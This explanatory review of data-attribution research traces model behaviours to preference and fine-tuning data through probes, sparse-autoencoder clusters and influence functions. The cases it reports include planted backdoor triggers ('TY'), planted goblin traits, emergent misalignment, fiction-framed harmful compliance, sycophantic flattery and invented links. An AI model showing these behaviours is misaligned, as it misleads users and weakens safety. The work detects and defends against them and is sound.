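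Averaging the behavior vectors removes much of what is specific to each request. Suppose every vector is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and an unrelated part of length 3 that points in a random direction. A single vector then has a cosine of about 1/√(1 + 9), or 0.32, with the shared part. In the average of 150 vectors, the unrelated parts mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 3/√150, or 0.24, so the cosine rises to about 0.97.

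But the average also includes any incidental differences the 150 changes share, such as the apology that often opens a refusal. To check what the probe represents, Xiao and Aranguri steered the pre-DPO model with it, adding it to the model's activations as the model wrote answers. The model then complied more often with harmful requests that had formatting instructions, but its answers to the plain requests hardly changed. They tried layers 16 to 26 and used layer 20, one of the two where steering worked best.

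The steering test shows that the probe can cause the behavior, but it is weaker evidence that the probe is specific to formatting instructions. The model may already have been closer to complying with prompts with those instructions, in which case a general push toward compliance would affect them first.

The method extends Persona Vectors, an earlier technique that uses probes for a model's character traits to find the training data behind them.

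### Retraining on edited data

Xiao and Aranguri ranked about 378,000 pairs by their similarity to the probe, edited up to 30,000 of the highest-ranked ones and repeated DPO from the same starting point. That is about 8% of the data. They measured each reduction against a model retrained on the unedited dataset:

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
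| Delete the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | No noticeable loss in math or instruction following |
| Flip the top 30,000 pairs | 78% | Small loss in math |
| Delete all pairs with a response from any of four source models | 84% | No significant loss in math |

The researchers took the 120 test prompts from real conversations, while Grok 4 wrote the prompts used to build the probe. The improvement therefore extended to requests that were not used to choose the pairs. However, the test prompts all have a similar form. The researchers also tried two varied instructions per prompt and saw the same general trends, but only on ten prompts.

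The dataset is the same size as the mix for the 13B model, which has about 11,000 more prompts than the 7B mix. The extra prompts come from real conversations and contain constraints. They shouldn't bias the comparison, since the baseline model trained on the same data, but the baseline may not exactly match the released 7B model.

The researchers tested the same edits with two other rankings. One ranked pairs by how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one, based on GPT-5-mini's scores. The other used LESS, which estimates a training example's influence from gradients. Edits guided by each of the three rankings reduced the harmful behavior. When the researchers edited 30,000 pairs, the probe's ranking reduced it most.

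With the smallest deletion, of 3,000 pairs, the LLM judge and the gradient method did better than the probe, possibly because cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector. A pair whose responses differ only slightly can therefore rank as high as one whose responses differ greatly, as long as the difference points in the right direction. If a developer wants to delete as few pairs as possible, the probe may not be the best choice.

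The researchers also had the LLM judge consider instruction following along with toxicity, but this did not significantly improve the results. That counts somewhat against the idea that pairs with formatting constraints were the main cause, because a ranking that ignored the constraints worked about as well. Ordinary pairs that reward harmful answers may have weakened refusals in general, but the effect appeared only where the model was already least likely to refuse.

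### Lost refusals without harmful training responses

After the top 30,000 pairs were removed, 37% of the harmful behavior remained. Some of it may come from similar pairs further down the ranking. Some may also come from how DPO changes probabilities, which can weaken refusals even when neither response in a pair is harmful.

The DPO loss depends on how much more likely the chosen response has become relative to the rejected one. Suppose both are refusals that start with a probability of 0.30, and training lowers the chosen one to 0.20 and the rejected one to 0.05. The ratio between them rises from 1 to 4, so the loss falls. But their combined probability also falls, from 0.60 to 0.25, and the 0.35 they lost goes to other responses, which may be harmful.

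*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement and shows it in Gemma 2B. For some unsafe prompts, the model at first generated two refusals, and a reward model marked one as preferred. After DPO on such pairs, Gemma complied with the requests.

A probe for compliance would tend to miss pairs in which both responses are refusals, because the difference vector between them mainly reflects tone and wording. It is unknown whether such pairs contributed to OLMo 2's loss of refusals. Retraining without the flagged pairs changed the model, which shows that the flagged pairs were responsible for a large part of the loss.

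### Removing whole source models

The responses came from 20 models, including GPT-4o, Falcon 7B and several versions of Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. For each model, Xiao and Aranguri calculated what percentage of its chosen responses appeared among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They then deleted every pair in which either response came from one of the four models with the highest percentages.

Each ranking method pointed to a different set of four models. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that keeps the 150 behavior vectors separate and scores a pair by its highest similarity to any of them:

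score(d) = max cos(d, b_i), for i = 1 to 150

A pair can score highly this way if it closely matches one kind of harmful request, even if it doesn't resemble the average. Suppose a pair has a cosine of 0.7 with three of the 150 vectors and about 0 with the rest. Its average cosine would be only about 0.014, but its maximum would be 0.7. However, one odd behavior vector can bring in many irrelevant pairs.

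The edit that achieved the 84% reduction probably deleted far more data than the others, so the result doesn't show that blaming source models is more precise than ranking pairs. If the 20 models had contributed equally and every pair had combined two different models, 37% of pairs, or about 139,000, would include at least one of the four. That is more than four times as many as in the largest edit of individual pairs. The result does suggest that developers who still have a choice of models would benefit from checking how readily each one complies with harmful requests before adding its responses to the pool.

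### What the rankings cost

Once the probe existed, ranking the whole dataset took about 12 hours on one H100 processor, or $30 at the rental price the researchers assumed. The gradient method took 128 hours, or about $320, and the LLM judge cost $500 in fees.

These figures leave out the cost of building the probe. GPT-5-mini scored 3.2 million answers for it, 100 for each of 8,000 prompts under four conditions. The LLM judge scored only about 756,000 responses, two for every training pair. At the judge's price per response, scoring the answers for the probe would have cost about $2,100, although shorter answers would cost less. This cost also applies to the gradient method, which relied on the same 150 prompts, but not to the LLM judge.

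For a single behavior, the LLM judge could therefore be the cheapest option overall. The probe becomes relatively cheaper as an auditor traces more behaviors, because the auditor can compute the datapoint difference vectors once and compare them with any number of probes, but has to rerun an LLM judge on the dataset for each new behavior. Building a probe could also cost much less with fewer answers per prompt.

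### Looking for behaviors without choosing one first

The probe requires an auditor to know what to look for. Xiao and Aranguri also tried an unsupervised method, which starts with random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and random pairs from the training data. It produces the table of cosine similarities mentioned earlier, with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair. A small invented version might look like this:

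| Test prompt, and how the answer changed | Pair 1: chosen complies, rejected refuses | Pair 2: chosen refuses, rejected complies | Pair 3: chosen is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, from refusal to compliance | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Another harmful request, same change | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Greeting, from a short to a long reply | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Ward's method groups similar rows together and similar columns together. In this example, it would put the two harmful requests next to each other because their rows are nearly the same. In a large table, the groups appear as blocks of high or low similarity, and an auditor can read a few prompts and pairs from each block to see what they have in common.

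In the real table, the cluster of pairs that reward compliance and the cluster of pairs that reward refusal both matched harmful requests that the model refused before DPO and answered after it. The dataset rewarded both behaviors, but on these requests the model learned to comply. An auditor who had read only a few of the pairs that reward refusal might have expected DPO to make the model safer.

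Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that this method alone would have found the effect of formatting instructions. Only some of the harmful prompts in these clusters had an added instruction. A developer could have seen from the table that refusals were weakening, but would still have had to work out under what conditions. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that describing the clusters automatically could help with this.

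Random sampling also makes rare behaviors hard to find. If a behavior affects one prompt in a thousand, a sample of 500 prompts has only a 39% chance of including an example, and a visible cluster needs several. The method is better suited to finding broad changes than rare failures, unless an auditor samples more heavily from the kinds of prompts that matter most.

### Whether the flagged labels are wrong

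Xiao and Aranguri say the highest-ranked pairs often appear mislabeled, and they take the success of flipping as a sign of systematic errors. But flipping should reduce harmful answers more than deletion does even if the original labels were right, because deletion only removes a pair's push toward compliance, while flipping replaces it with a push toward refusal. The results show how the labels affected the model, but not whether GPT-4o applied its instructions incorrectly.

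Many of the labels may be correct under those instructions. A vivid answer that follows every detail of a request can deserve a higher rating than a refusal when the rubric covers only helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. The problem would then be the rubric, and a more careful judge using it would produce the same labels.

The examples also don't all involve serious harm. Of the five highest-ranked pairs, three have prompts for comic stories with explicit content, and the other two ask for crude humor about a real athlete and a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. Among the five lowest-ranked pairs, where the chosen response refuses, one prompt asks for a sarcastic review of a children's television show. Reasonable policies would give different verdicts on these labels:

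| Request | Chosen response | Policy that forbids crude or insulting content | Policy that forbids only serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem mocking a public figure | Complies | Wrong | Right |
| Crude comedy about a real athlete | Complies | Wrong | Debatable |
| Exaggerated insults in a fantasy setting | Refuses | Right | Wrong |
| Sarcastic review of a children's show | Refuses | Wrong | Wrong |

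Of the four pairs, only the review has a label that is wrong under both policies, and the error is a needless refusal. The probe ranked that pair near the bottom of the list, so an auditor who edited only the top would leave it unchanged.

Even without a policy to judge them by, the labels for the poem and the fantasy insults look inconsistent, because both prompts ask for mockery but the labels favor compliance in one and refusal in the other. GPT-4o may have sometimes applied its own sense of what is harmful, since the rubric had no rule for this. Ten pairs from the two ends of a ranking can't show how common such conflicts are, or what most of the top 30,000 pairs contain. Some of those 30,000 probably have little to do with harmful requests, and flipping correct labels among them would explain why math scores fell slightly.

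Unlike Movva and colleagues' experiment with LMArena votes, this one included XSTest, a test for needless refusals. Deleting the top 30,000 pairs and flipping them both made such refusals slightly more common. The increase was small compared with the large reduction in harmful answers, but it would be expected, since both edits target rewards for compliance and keep the rewards for refusing harmless requests.

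With a written policy on which requests to refuse, an auditor could use both ends of the ranking. Near the top, the auditor could flip pairs that reward answering forbidden requests, and near the bottom, pairs that reward refusing permitted ones. Reading the 30,000 shortlisted pairs would take a person a long time, but an LLM judge could apply the policy to them for much less than it would cost to check the whole dataset.

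## Predicting what the Dolci and Tulu 3 preference data will teach

Xiao and Aranguri searched for the cause of a behavior they had already seen in a trained model. A developer would rather know before training which behaviors a dataset will strengthen. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) describe a method for predicting this, which they tried on Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train OLMo 3.

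Goodfire, the authors' company, has a commercial interest in the results. In *Predictive Data Debugging*, a June 2026 post about the same research, the company invites developers to sign up for early access to Silico, a product it is building around these techniques.

### Grouping pairs without using their labels

The method uses activations from the model that the developer is about to train, not text embeddings. Here, that model was Llama 3.1 8B, already fine-tuned on Dolci's example answers but not on its preference pairs. Bhalla and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on its activations. A single behavior can be spread across many of these narrow features, so they grouped features that tend to be active in the same texts. They kept 814 of these clusters.

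They then grouped the preference pairs. For each feature g, let c_g and r_g be the shares of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses on which the feature is active. The total activity of feature cluster m in pair i is

s(i,m) = Σ (c_g + r_g), for g in cluster m

Every pair has 814 such totals. The researchers left out the 5% of pairs with the least activity and used a form of k-means to sort the rest into 512 groups with a median size of 401 pairs.

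Swapping the two responses doesn't change s, so a pair whose chosen response refuses can be in the same group as a pair whose chosen response complies. If the researchers had grouped difference vectors instead, the labels would have influenced the groups, and finding that the chosen responses in a group were mostly of one kind would prove little.

The labels enter in the next step. A feature counts as present in a response if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens. For each pair and feature cluster, the researchers compute

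u(i,m) = (features present only in the chosen response − features present only in the rejected one) / features in cluster m

Δ(k,m) = average u in group k − average u in all other groups

Suppose a cluster has four features related to refusing. In one pair, three of them are present only in the rejected response, so u is −0.75. If the average u is −0.40 in this pair's group and −0.05 elsewhere, Δ is −0.35, which means refusing is more strongly associated with rejection in this group than in the rest of the dataset. Chosen responses may be longer across the dataset, which would make many features more common in them. Subtracting the outside average helps correct for this.

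The 512 groups and 814 feature clusters form about 417,000 combinations to rank, and some will look striking by chance. The researchers therefore recompute Δ on each half of the data and keep only combinations where it has the same sign in both. Pure noise would pass that check half the time, so they also rank combinations by the smaller of the two effects. In its public viewer for the Dolci results, Goodfire warns that the significance scores are useful for ranking but not literal p-values.

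Averaging can also hide groups with inconsistent labels. If half the pairs in a group reward refusals and half reward compliance, the effects cancel and the group never reaches the top of the list.

A companion analysis groups features that occur together in prompts, selects the pairs whose prompts express a group most strongly, and compares how the two responses differ in those pairs with how they differ in the rest. Unlike the response-only features of Movva and colleagues, this analysis can distinguish refusals of dangerous requests from refusals of ordinary requests for advice. In both analyses, GPT-5-mini describes the clusters and a person reads the examples.

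### What the R² of 0.9 measures

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama on Dolci with DPO. They had the model answer Dolci prompts before and after training and measured how much the activity of each feature cluster changed. They compared these changes with the differences between chosen and rejected responses in the data. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes (R² = 0.9). The analysis that starts from prompts had an R² of 0.58.

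Features that were more common in chosen responses generally became more common in the model's answers, which is what DPO is supposed to do. The paper doesn't compare its predictions with simpler ones, such as those based on counts of headings, links and stock refusal phrases. A few large shifts in formatting could also produce a high R² even if the predictions for rarer behaviors were poor.

The test used prompts from the training data and the same features for both the prediction and the outcome. So it can't show how well the predictions hold for new kinds of prompts, or reveal changes that the features miss. Goodfire makes a broader claim in its post, where it presents the 0.9 as a match with "what the model actually learns."

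The most surprising findings came from the weaker, prompt-based analysis. Its clusters often cover only about 0.1% of the data, and Bhalla and colleagues expect such small clusters to have less visible effects on the model.

### Harmful requests presented as fiction

The analysis of responses showed that some groups of Dolci pairs reward compliance with unsafe requests. The prompts often use fiction as an excuse. In one, the user invents a world without ethics and asks the model, as a character in it, to help obtain an illegal substance. The chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses. The model itself refused a request about an illegal weapon, presented as research for a thriller, before DPO but complied with it afterward.

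Bhalla and colleagues measured the effect in Llama 3.1 8B and two OLMo models trained on Dolci, and in a 70B Llama model trained on the 337,000 pairs of Tulu 3's preference data. All four gave more harmful responses after DPO. For Tulu 3, the paper reports this increase and a fix for it, but no clusters.

The repair didn't use the feature clusters either. Once the researchers knew that refusals were weakening, they computed a refusal direction, much like the probe for OLMo 2. This direction is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. They scored each response by how far its activations pointed in this direction, and tried several ways to use the scores.

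The simplest was to delete the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response refused most strongly compared with the chosen one. Another was reward shaping, which leaves the data alone and adds a term to the DPO loss:

L = −log σ( g + λ(a_chosen − a_rejected) )

Here g is the gap between the two responses' scores under ordinary DPO, a is a response's refusal score on a standardized scale, and λ sets the strength of the correction. For refusals, λ is negative. Suppose λ is −2 and the refusal scores of the two responses differ by 2. At the start of training, g is zero, and the pairs have these weights in the gradient:

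| Pair | Added term | Weight with reward shaping | Weight in ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen complies, rejected refuses | +4 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Chosen refuses, rejected complies | −4 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Pairs that reward compliance lose almost all their influence, as if the researchers had deleted them. The pairs that reward refusal count about twice as much as before, an effect that deleting pairs can't produce.

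| Model and version | Harmful responses | Harmless requests answered | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before DPO | 15.7% | 88.8% | 40.4% |
| Ordinary DPO on Dolci | 21.7% | 98.8% | 43.4% |
| DPO with 5% of pairs deleted | 15.6% | 96.0% | 42.9% |
| DPO with reward shaping | 4.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
| Llama 70B before DPO | 7.4% | 88.4% | 50.7% |
| Ordinary DPO on Tulu 3 | 19.7% | 97.6% | 62.3% |
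| DPO with 5% of pairs deleted | 5.0% | 94.0% | 62.2% |
| DPO with reward shaping | 0.3% | 85.6% | 63.1% |

Both corrections restored safety and kept most or all of the benchmark gains. The 8B results may overstate how well the methods work because they come from the best of several settings, but the researchers tried only one setting of each method on the 70B model.

The table also shows that ordinary DPO made the models answer more harmless requests, as developers want, because the data taught compliance in general. Reward shaping reversed this increase too, and three of the four models ended up answering fewer harmless requests than before DPO. Deletion brought harmful responses down to the level before DPO or below in all four models, while they still answered more harmless requests than before DPO. Bhalla and colleagues favor reward shaping for safety, but deletion looks like the better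 choice for a developer who also cares about needless refusals.

### Steering and prompting during training

Activation steering adds a direction to the model's activations during training. If steering already produces an unwanted behavior, training puts less pressure on the model to learn it, and the developer removes the steering afterward. For refusals, the result depended on which responses the researchers applied steering to. Steering the 70B model away from refusal on chosen responses, so that it would have to learn to refuse more strongly, lowered the rate of harmful responses only from 19.7% to 17.9%. The rate fell to 8.8% when they instead steered the model toward refusal on rejected responses. Steering on chosen responses also made the refusal direction less effective at controlling the trained model, which suggests that training had partly worked around the steering.

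Inoculation prompting applies the same idea through a written instruction. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts, so that the model can learn the behavior as a response to that request instead of as a general habit, and leaves the request out when people use the model. This method didn't consistently improve safety, and the researchers dropped it from those experiments.

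Reward shaping can also strengthen a trait, but doing so can lower benchmark accuracy. When the researchers used it to make Llama more playful, average accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points at the weakest setting and 10.7 at the strongest. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the baseline at every setting when they encouraged a poetic style only on about 6,400 creative-writing pairs.

### Invented links, flattery and fan fiction

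The prompt-based analysis pointed to four narrower habits. The researchers wrote or collected 100 test prompts for each and compared Llama before DPO, after ordinary DPO and after DPO with their most successful correction:

| Habit | Measure | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Best correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented web links on sensitive topics | Links that didn't work | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Flattery in reply to nonsensical physics | Praise, from 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
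| Odd fan fiction | Typical elements, from 1 to 7 | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Recognizing AI benchmarks | Benchmarks named correctly | 8% | 25% | 23% |

The links appeared in answers to requests for resources on subjects such as stigma and discrimination. In the training examples, the chosen response lists publications with web addresses, while the rejected one names organizations or gives general suggestions. A judge who didn't open the links could easily prefer the response with links. The researchers counted a link as invented if an automated request to it failed. Some real pages block such requests, but that is unlikely to explain an elevenfold increase.

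The physics examples show how a correct label can teach a bad habit. In one pair, a user complains that nobody explains what a photon is. The chosen response calls the complaint profoundly valid before promising a clear definition. The rejected response gives a stiff definition and then praises its own accuracy. The chosen response is probably better, so flipping the label would teach worse explanations along with less flattery. Scores on broad sycophancy tests barely changed after DPO, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the problem.

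The fan fiction is about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The chosen responses tell the story and the rejected ones politely decline. Ai2, Dolci's creator, contrasts this case with harmful requests, which researchers already knew to test. Both prompts printed in the paper end with a formatting requirement, like the prompts that weakened OLMo 2's refusals. Whether the labels are wrong depends on the developer's policy on crude humor.

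The corrections had little effect here. The best one removed about 15% of the increase in invented links and 44% of the increase in flattery, but Bhalla and colleagues consider only the reduction in links statistically reliable.

These results also weaken the claim that the method finds the examples responsible for a behavior. The researchers deleted 9,732 pairs whose chosen responses contained web links, yet most of the invented links remained. Deleting the fan fiction cluster, about 0.3% of the data, left the score at 3.91, slightly higher than with ordinary DPO. The researchers later found a much larger cluster of such stories in the example answers used before DPO, and they suggest that other preference pairs had amplified what the model had already learned. Retraining supports the diagnosis for refusals, but for invented links and fan fiction the clusters are only partial evidence, and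 the cause may be in other data.

### Planting goblins in the data

Bhalla and colleagues tested the corrections on a problem whose cause they knew, because they had added it to the data themselves. For about 5% of Dolci's prompts, they had GPT-4.1-mini write a new chosen response that mentioned goblins and a new rejected response that didn't. They also rewrote about 5% of the example answers used in the earlier fine-tuning stage to mention goblins, because DPO can hardly strengthen a behavior that a model almost never shows. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to benchmark questions.

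The researchers then repeated DPO with four corrections: reward shaping, steering, inoculation prompting and token filtering, which during training ignores individual words linked to the trait. All four greatly reduced the goblins. Token filtering was less reliable for traits spread over a whole answer, such as formality or overconfidence.

The test shows that the corrections can remove a known trait, but not that the method can discover an unknown one. The researchers built their goblin detector from examples written to contain goblins. Goodfire says in its post that the pipeline identified the planted problem, but the paper doesn't describe a search that found goblins without the researchers specifying them in advance. A simple text search would also have found the goblins.

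### Untested claims about embeddings and language models

Goodfire argues that its approach is better than clustering text embeddings because an embedding combines every aspect of a text in one vector, while features separate them. But an auditor can also separate embeddings into features with a sparse autoencoder, as Movva and colleagues did. Goodfire also argues that a language model reading the dataset has to guess what another model will learn, whereas activations allow a direct measurement. But the activations measure how the model represents the pairs before training, so any claim about what it will learn from them is still a prediction.

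Neither the post nor the paper tests the method against embedding clusters or a language model reading the pairs. Bhalla and colleagues did compare sparse autoencoder features with other tools that use activations. They tried to stop Llama from learning one formatting habit at a time, such as bold text, emoji or tables, and checked what happened to the others. Corrections based on linear probes tended to reduce all the habits together. Those based on sparse autoencoder features affected the other habits less, but also reduced formatting less overall. This supports the claim that features can separate related traits, but the experiment tested controlling known habits, not finding unknown ones.

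A fair comparison would not cost much. An auditor could cluster Dolci with text embeddings, have a language model predict from each cluster what DPO will change, and score those predictions on the same answers that Bhalla and colleagues used. A language model could also read every pair, which would cost roughly $340 at the price Xiao and Aranguri paid to have one score the OLMo 2 data.

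## Gradient-based attribution compared with activation probes

Clusters and probes show which preference pairs resemble a behavior. Data attribution concerns how the trained model would differ if an example had been absent. Retraining without the example would test this directly, but doing so for every pair in OLMo 2's data would take about 378,000 training runs. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect using a single trained model. They rely on gradients, which describe how a quantity changes with the model's parameters, while a probe uses only activations.

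### Deriving the influence function

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, start by giving one example, z, a small extra weight ε in training:

θ(ε) = the parameters θ that minimize (1/N) Σ L(z_i, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Here N is the number of training examples and L is the loss on one of them. The derivation then takes three steps:

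1. Compute ∇L(z), the gradient of the loss on the example. This is the direction in which the extra weight pushes the parameters, with the sign reversed.
2. Allow for the rest of the data. The parameters move until the other examples push back equally hard. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, measures this resistance in every direction. The forces balance when H(dθ/dε) + ∇L(z) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z).
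3. Choose a number f that measures the behavior, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer, and combine its gradient with the result of step 2.

Influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

A positive influence means that giving z more weight would raise f. Deleting z corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the predicted change in f is −1/N times the influence.

In an invented example, a reward model has only two parameters, a weight for compliance and a weight for length. It has 1,000 training pairs, whose labels balance out so that both weights are zero. The Hessian has rows (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1), and its inverse has rows (10, −10) and (−10, 20). Because both weights are zero, the gradient of a pair's Bradley–Terry loss is −0.5 times its difference vector. The behavior f is the compliance weight, so ∇f is (1, 0).

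| Pair | Difference vector (compliance, length) | Cosine with a compliance probe | Influence on the compliance weight | Predicted change if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 5 | −0.005 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | −5 | +0.005 |
| C | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

Pair C rewards compliance, so a probe would give it a high score. But deleting the pair wouldn't change the compliance weight, because the model fits it by adjusting the length weight, which disturbs the fit on the other pairs less. Pair B has nothing to do with compliance, yet it lowers the compliance weight. In this dataset, the more compliant response also tends to be longer, so when pair B raises the length weight, the compliance weight falls to compensate.

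The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neither is normally true of a neural network, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match actual retraining poorly. Influence functions instead approximate the effect of a small change that keeps the model close to its current parameters and outputs. To get an invertible matrix, the researchers replace H with a related matrix and add a small constant to its diagonal.

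### EK-FAC and LESS

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues use, treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the matrix with two much smaller ones. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other how the gradients at its outputs do. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces about 280 trillion entries to 34 million, and an auditor can invert the two small matrices separately. The approximation assumes that layers don't interact and that inputs and output gradients are independent. EK-FAC partly corrects for this by directly measuring how much the gradients vary along each main direction.

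An auditor also needs to compute ∇f · H⁻¹ only once before multiplying it by each example's gradient. Grosse and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. It was about as accurate as an older, far slower method, but it still requires a gradient for every training example.

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), one of the methods that Xiao and Aranguri tried on OLMo 2, avoids computing the Hessian. A small training step on example z changes the loss on a target example z′ by about −η∇L(z′) · ∇L(z), where η is the step size. Examples whose gradients point the same way as the target's should therefore help the most. LESS computes gradients only for a small set of added parameters, less than 2% of the model's size, and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. It compares gradients by cosine similarity because short answers have larger gradients and would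 otherwise dominate.

Computing the gradients for about 270,000 examples took 48 hours on one A100 processor, and each new target then took less than a minute. The score cannot replace retraining, because this kind of influence, as Xia and colleagues note, "does not permit counterfactual reasoning." It also ignores overlap, so two identical examples each get the same score they would get alone.

The evidence that LESS picks useful examples is mixed. In Xia and colleagues' tests, training on the 5% of examples that LESS ranked highest beat training on a random 5% for three models on three benchmarks. But in *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that with Llama 3 8B, LESS scored slightly below the average of three random selections on each of their three benchmarks. A method based on activation similarity matched or beat that average.

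### Replacing a test output with a direction

An influence function needs a measure of the behavior, and researchers often use a single test output, which contains much besides the behavior. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model that urges violent revenge and also mentions identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions mainly pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

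Concept Influence replaces the output with a direction v in activation space, which can be a probe or a sparse autoencoder feature. The quantity f becomes v · a(x), the strength of that direction in the model's activations on a test input x. For the revenge example, this method identified training data about criminality and conspiracy theories as influential.

A direction can also score data without any gradients. Persona Vectors, a 2025 method, starts from a plain description of a character trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the resulting vector as the difference between the average activations of two groups of responses. To screen training data, researchers use the projection difference:

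v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here y is the training response to prompt x, and y′ is the model's own answer to the same prompt. A high value means the training response shows more of the trait than the model's own answer does.

Kowal and colleagues argue that this score and a plain linear probe are both first-order approximations of Concept Influence. Each step makes the calculation simpler but adds an assumption:

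| Score | Added assumption |
|---|---|
| −∇(v · a) · H⁻¹∇L | None beyond those of influence functions |
| −∇(v · a) · ∇L | The Hessian is roughly the identity matrix |
| −v · ∇ₐL | A matrix M, which links the test input to the training example, is also roughly the identity |
| v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] | The gap between the two answers' activations points in the direction that would lower the loss |
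| v · a(x, y) | The model's own answer can be ignored |

In the third row, ∇ₐL is the gradient with respect to activations instead of parameters. The chain rule gives the matrix M = J_test J_trainᵀ, where each J describes how the parameters affect the activations for one input. Setting M to the identity removes the test input from the formula.

These are strong assumptions. In the two-parameter example, dropping the Hessian gives pairs A and C the same score, even though deleting C would not change the compliance weight. Kowal and colleagues don't bound the error at any step, so their argument is a reason to think probes might work but not a guarantee that they will. They also warn that the plain probe can flag responses that the model would have given anyway, so training on those responses would teach it little.

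The argument is about fine-tuning on single responses, not DPO. However, projecting a preference pair's difference vector onto a probe gives almost the same formula, with the rejected response in place of the model's own answer.

### Filtering misaligned data and OASST1

Kowal and colleagues first tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on datasets of extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty math, each mixed with an equal amount of good data. They then removed the examples that scored highest for the "evil" trait and retrained the model.

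Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The probe and the projection difference did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. On the faulty math data, where the connection to an evil persona is remote, the probe sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples. An auditor looking for an unexpected side effect should therefore not rely on a probe alone.

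The second test used OASST1, a collection of human-written conversations, about 2% to 3% of which are toxic. The researchers ranked the English examples by their estimated contribution to the evil trait, kept only the safest ones and fine-tuned a model on them. According to the text, they used the older Qwen2-7B because Qwen2.5 already followed instructions too well for the test, but the model is listed as Qwen2.5-7B in a figure caption.

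| Training data | Evil score (0 to 100) | Capability (MTBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 38 |
| All of the English data | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5%, chosen by the probe | 0.8 | 67 |

Training on the 5% of the data selected by the probe gave the best result of any method, keeping the full gain in capability and avoiding most of the increase in harmful answers. Part of the safety benefit probably comes from training on less data, since the evil score generally rose with the amount of data used. The scores were also low throughout, so the test shows little about models with serious problems.

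The probe was also much faster. On 1,000 examples from the opinions dataset, it took 57 seconds, compared with 142 for the projection difference, 1,161 for influence functions and 1,170 for Concept Influence. The probe was about 20 times as fast as influence functions, even without counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. Kowal and colleagues recommend probes when the training data and the behavior are closely related, and gradients when they are only distantly related.

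### Tracing harmful answers through activation gradients

Representation gradient tracing combines the two approaches by using gradients with respect to activations. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (ICLR 2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe each example with two vectors from one layer. The first is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarizes the request. The second is the gradient at the first token of the response, which shows how the activation would have to change to make that response more likely. They join the two vectors and rank training examples by cosine similarity to a bad test output.

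The test used 5,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 250 were planted. In one version, the planted examples were harmful answers. In the other, their prompts began with a trigger, "TY", and their responses had an altered sentiment. The table shows what share of the 100 highest-ranked examples were planted. Random selection would give 5%.

| Method | Harmful, Llama 2 7B | Harmful, Llama 3 8B | Trigger, Llama 2 7B | Trigger, Llama 3 8B |
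|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation gradient tracing | 99.6% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| LESS | 42.5% | 45.3% | 8.5% | 4.9% |
| Influence functions | 5.6% | 22.5% | 5.3% | 3.1% |

The method was also fast. For Llama 2 7B, it took 0.37 hours, compared with 0.56 for LESS and 20 for influence functions.

These tests show that the method can retrieve planted examples, but not how much the model would change if it were trained without them. The tests may also be unusually easy, because the planted prompts are harmful requests or begin with the same trigger. Activation similarity alone could be enough to identify them, whatever their effect on the model.

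Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and scored each method by how well it ranked the unsafe ones, with 1 as a perfect score. For Llama 3.1 8B, plain similarity between activations scored 0.989, but this fell to 0.585 when the researchers added safe look-alikes, such as refusals of toxic requests. LESS, a gradient-based method, fell from 0.627 to 0.372, while WildGuard, a model trained to recognize unsafe text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

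Preference datasets contain many such look-alikes, because one response to a harmful request often refuses and the other complies. Difference vectors might work better on them, but Jiao and colleagues didn't test any.

### Detecting labeler bias in HH-RLHF

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied influence functions directly to preference pairs. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and flipped some labels to imitate two kinds of biased annotator. Imitating an annotator who favored longer responses changed 6.56% of the labels, and imitating one who favored sycophantic responses, which flatter the user or agree too readily, changed 4.17%. They then trained Llama 3 8B as a reward model on each version.

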